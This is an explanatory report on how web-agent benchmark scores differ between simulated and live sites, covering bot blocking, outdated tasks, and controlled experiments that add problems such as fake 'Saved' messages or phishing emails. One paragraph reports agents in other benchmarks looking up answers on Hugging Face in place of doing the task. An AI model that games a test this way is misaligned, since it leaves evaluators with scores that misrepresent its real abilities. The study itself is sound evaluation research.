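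Other failures on live sites have nothing to do with the agent's skill. Besides the 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks that bot detection blocked, the WebHarbor team found that 22% of WebVoyager tasks were outdated. One requires finding flights for 15 March 2024, which no agent can do now. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection when they built Online-Mind2Web in 2025, so many of the blocks may have appeared since then.

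A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share q of the live tasks is impossible and counts as failure, and that the rest are exactly as hard as on the replicas. Then:

live score = (1 − q) × replica score

With q at 22%, the four agents should score between 49% and 61% on live WebVoyager. Three scored higher than predicted, and GPT-5.1 scored only about 2 points lower. Outdated tasks could therefore explain nearly all of the gap, even if the replicas are no easier to use than the live sites. But they may not be the cause, since a judge might accept a sensible answer to an outdated task. If the live scores already exclude invalid attempts, the gap must have another cause.

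Blocked visits can also change how agents rank. Suppose agent A completes 80% of the tasks it can reach, but sites block it on 40% of all tasks. Agent B completes 60% of the tasks it can reach, and sites block it on 10%. The live scores are 48% for A and 54% for B. A simulation would rank A first, which is the correct order for someone comparing how well the agents use websites. The live ranking is more useful to a company that needs an agent for those particular sites and can't get them to unblock A.

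The open web can also raise scores, because it allows shortcuts that a sealed simulation doesn't. The simple search agent used Google to avoid navigating the sites, and Kapoor and colleagues found agents in other benchmarks that looked up the answers on Hugging Face instead of doing the task.

### Changing one feature of a simulated page

A simulated test and a live one may differ in the site, the tasks and the judge. Researchers can isolate the effect of a single difficulty by adding it to a simulated site and giving agents the same tasks with and without it.

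Yuan and colleagues report no such comparison for the pop-ups, cookie notices and delays in WebForge, so their effect on scores is unknown. When they removed screenshots and left the model with only the page's DOM, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 75.9% to 59.2%. As evidence that WebForge's scores carry over, they point out that its top models rank in the same order on another browser benchmark. But they compare only three models, and one of the three is GPT-5.2 on WebForge but GPT-5 on the other benchmark.

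*OpenApps* (2025) tests how agents respond to changes in design and content. It has six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a map, and can produce thousands of versions of each, with changes such as a dark background, larger text or different messages. Agents performed fairly consistently when they repeated a task in the same version, but the success rates of many agents varied by more than 50% across versions. Some agents got stuck in loops or invented actions only in certain versions. A benchmark with one fixed design can therefore give a consistent score that would be very different with another design. The apps are invented and simpler than commercial products, so the size of the effect could differ on real sites. *StressWeb* (2026) also introduces planned disturbances into controlled websites to find where agents fail.

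The most detailed experiment is by Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They wrote 519 tasks for seven self-hosted websites and ran each twice, once on the normal site and once with a single problem added, keeping the instruction and the test for success the same. Every problem had to be realistic, visible to the agent, and possible for a competent user to get around.

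Some problems are in the site's content from the start, such as a phishing email in the inbox. Others alter the stored data, interfere with a server response or change the page in the browser. At the end, a program checks the server's data.

| Agent | Normal sites | With a problem added | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 |
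| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 |

The added problems lowered the agents' scores by 22.9 points on average but affected people much less. On the 140 tasks that people tried, their success rate fell by 10 points on the first attempt, from 76.4% to 66.4%, and by 5.7 points when they repeated the same task straight away.

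All six agents kept their rank, even though every score fell sharply. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, so luck is a poor explanation. The leads shrank, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage over Gemini 3 Flash falling from 9 points to 2. But in the phone tests in *AndroidReality*, some models changed rank when researchers added interruptions.

The models' ranking changed more with the type of observation than with the added problems. The six agents read the page as text, but Yin and colleagues also ran three of the models with screenshots only, in a different agent program. With screenshots, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.7% on the normal sites, Gemini 3.1 Pro 28.1% and GPT-5.4 10.2%. Opus had scored lowest of the three with text. A model's score with one type of observation is therefore a poor guide to its score with another, even on the same simulated sites.

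### Which problems cost most

Yin and colleagues group the problems by what the agent has to do to recover. The table gives the average drop for the six agents that read text.

| What the agent has to do | Example of a problem | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Give up on a blocked path and try another | The server rejects a change because of a conflict | 33 points |
| Check that an action worked | The page shows "Saved" but nothing was saved | 33 |
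| Find the right item among misleading ones | The inbox contains phishing emails | 26 |
| Revise the plan | A required earlier step is missing | 17 |
| Keep track of what is done | A list changes its order | 14 |
| Wait or retry | The site responds slowly | About 10 |
| Find another way to do something | A button is hidden | 7 |

False reports of success hurt agents' performance the most. In 504 attempts, the site confirmed an action it had not carried out, and agents failed 70% of those attempts. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on the Amazon-like site, received a confirmation and declared the task complete without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the normal site.

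In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for these six agents, the agent likewise ended the attempt itself even though a required change was missing. Checking the order page before finishing might have helped, but more time or steps would not have.

Slow responses lowered scores comparatively little, as they did in the tests on physical phones, but that estimate rests on only about 25 tasks. When buttons were hidden, agents failed about a third of the tasks they had completed on the normal sites. The table shows only a very small drop for hidden buttons, partly because agents failed many of those tasks even on the normal sites.

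A developer can't subtract 22.9 points from a simulated score to predict a live one, because every task in the experiment had a problem that the researchers chose. Nobody has measured how often agents run into such problems on live sites. If one live task in five had such a problem, and the average drop on those tasks was still 22.9 points, the overall score would fall by less than 5 points.
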